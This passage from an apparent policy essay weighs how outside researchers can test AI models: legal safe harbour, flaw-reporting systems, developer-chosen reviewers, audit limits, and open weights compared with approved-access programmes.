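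Protection has improved since then but is still incomplete. OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to some research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. But a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs reward programmes for many companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that choose to adopt it agree not to take legal action against good-faith testers and to support them if somebody else does.

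Open weights remove some of these obstacles, because no company can close the account of someone who runs the model at home. Longpre and colleagues give this as a reason so many testers chose Llama 2. But under its licence, users lost their rights to the model if they used its output in a lawsuit over intellectual property, and Meta reserved the right to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. Cancelling a licence doesn't delete anyone's copy, but it could easily deter a university researcher who wants to publish.

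Testers also need somewhere to send what they find. Software has established ways to report and catalogue vulnerabilities, such as the CVE list. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that AI needs similar arrangements: a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaws, and a shared system that passes each report to everyone affected. The shared system is important because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

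A reporting system achieves little if companies can ignore the reports. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that companies varied greatly in how likely they were to respond at all. Software vendors have a reason to act because the person who finds a flaw can eventually publish it. A tester who has signed a non-disclosure agreement may not have that option, so requiring companies to answer would be especially useful in private programmes. A company might, for example, have to say within a fixed time whether it accepts the report, what it will do about it, and when the tester may publish.

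### The objection that developers choose their reviewers

Even with all these protections, the developer would control who examines a closed model in depth. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) calls developers the "gatekeepers" of access programmes and warns that they can favour research that threatens their business less. Longpre and colleagues had a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programmes, while some applicants elsewhere never heard back.

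Reviewers chosen by a company also have a reason to stay on good terms with it. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that the security firm Cathedral would help test its defences, and the announcement quoted Cathedral's chief executive praising OpenAI for "setting an important example". Cathedral may well do a thorough job. But Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose accounting frauds went on despite outside audits, as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their money from a few large clients.

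The developer can also limit the work after choosing the reviewers. Brundage and colleagues report that companies can substantially influence when evaluators test a model, what they test, and what they publish. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that evaluators often get little information and time. A company that dislikes the findings can refuse the evaluators access to its next model.

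Outsiders also can't confirm that the version they tested is the one people use. A company can change a model's instructions, relax a filter, or send some users' questions to a different model without telling anyone. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They think the top two aren't feasible yet. By contrast, two people who download an open-weight model can compare their files to confirm that they have the same weights, though they can't tell what an online service is running.

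The most important people that approved access leaves out are outsiders nobody thought to invite. No list of approved reviewers would have included Andres Freund, who found the XZ Utils backdoor by accident. Approved access also requires the company's agreement, which companies with the most to hide are the least likely to give. DeepSeek would hardly have approved CrowdStrike's study of political bias, but CrowdStrike didn't need permission because the weights were public.

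Tse and colleagues argue that open weights let civil society groups, regulators and business users check whether a model behaves as its developer claims. These groups may ask questions that neither the developer nor its usual evaluators would consider.

### A few specialists or a large public?

Supporters of restricted access can reply that outsiders who are free to examine a model often don't. In 2025, OpenAI held a contest to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model. More than 5,900 people joined, but the ranking had only about 600 entries, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). Some entries came from teams, so more than 600 people may have contributed, but even among people who had taken the trouble to sign up, most probably never submitted anything.

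The software record also suggests that skill and money matter more than permission to look. Anyone could have searched Firefox's code, but Mozilla's own staff, using a closed model, found most of the bugs that Mozilla fixed in April 2026. Brundage and colleagues likewise note that the results of attack tests depend on the testers' skill. Ten specialists with a year's funding and full access to a model might find more than thousands of people who try a few prompts each.

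This is a good argument for paying specialists, but it doesn't answer the objection about who chooses them. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities, non-profits or public bodies could decide which researchers get access. Each organisation would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse through them. Meta already uses the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. But a company could still accept only friendly partners, so the arrangement would work better if the law required companies to take part.

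Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to a model's internals and to versions without safeguards. But Charnock and colleagues note that the code doesn't explain what appropriate access means in practice, which leaves companies a lot of room to offer less than evaluators need.

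### Comparing the options

| Option | Who can review | What they can examine | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online access | Anyone with an account | Answers to prompts | Yes |
| Rewards for flaws | From a selected group to thousands of people | Usually answers to prompts | Yes |
| Approved researchers | Usually a few teams | Potentially everything, including training data, but usually much less | Yes, unless the weights leak |
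| Government institutes | A few public bodies | Answers and sometimes internal documents | Yes |
| Staged release of a closed model | Selected organisations, then more | Mostly answers to prompts | Yes |
| Staged release of weights | Selected partners, then anyone | Answers at first, then the weights | Only before the weights are out |
| Immediate release of weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | The weights, but usually not the training data | No |

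Only a public release currently gives large numbers of independent people access to a leading model's weights. Research services on the developer's computers could partly substitute for a release if universities or public bodies chose the users and the developer couldn't stop them from publishing. These services would still exclude people like Freund, who find problems without having set out to look for them.
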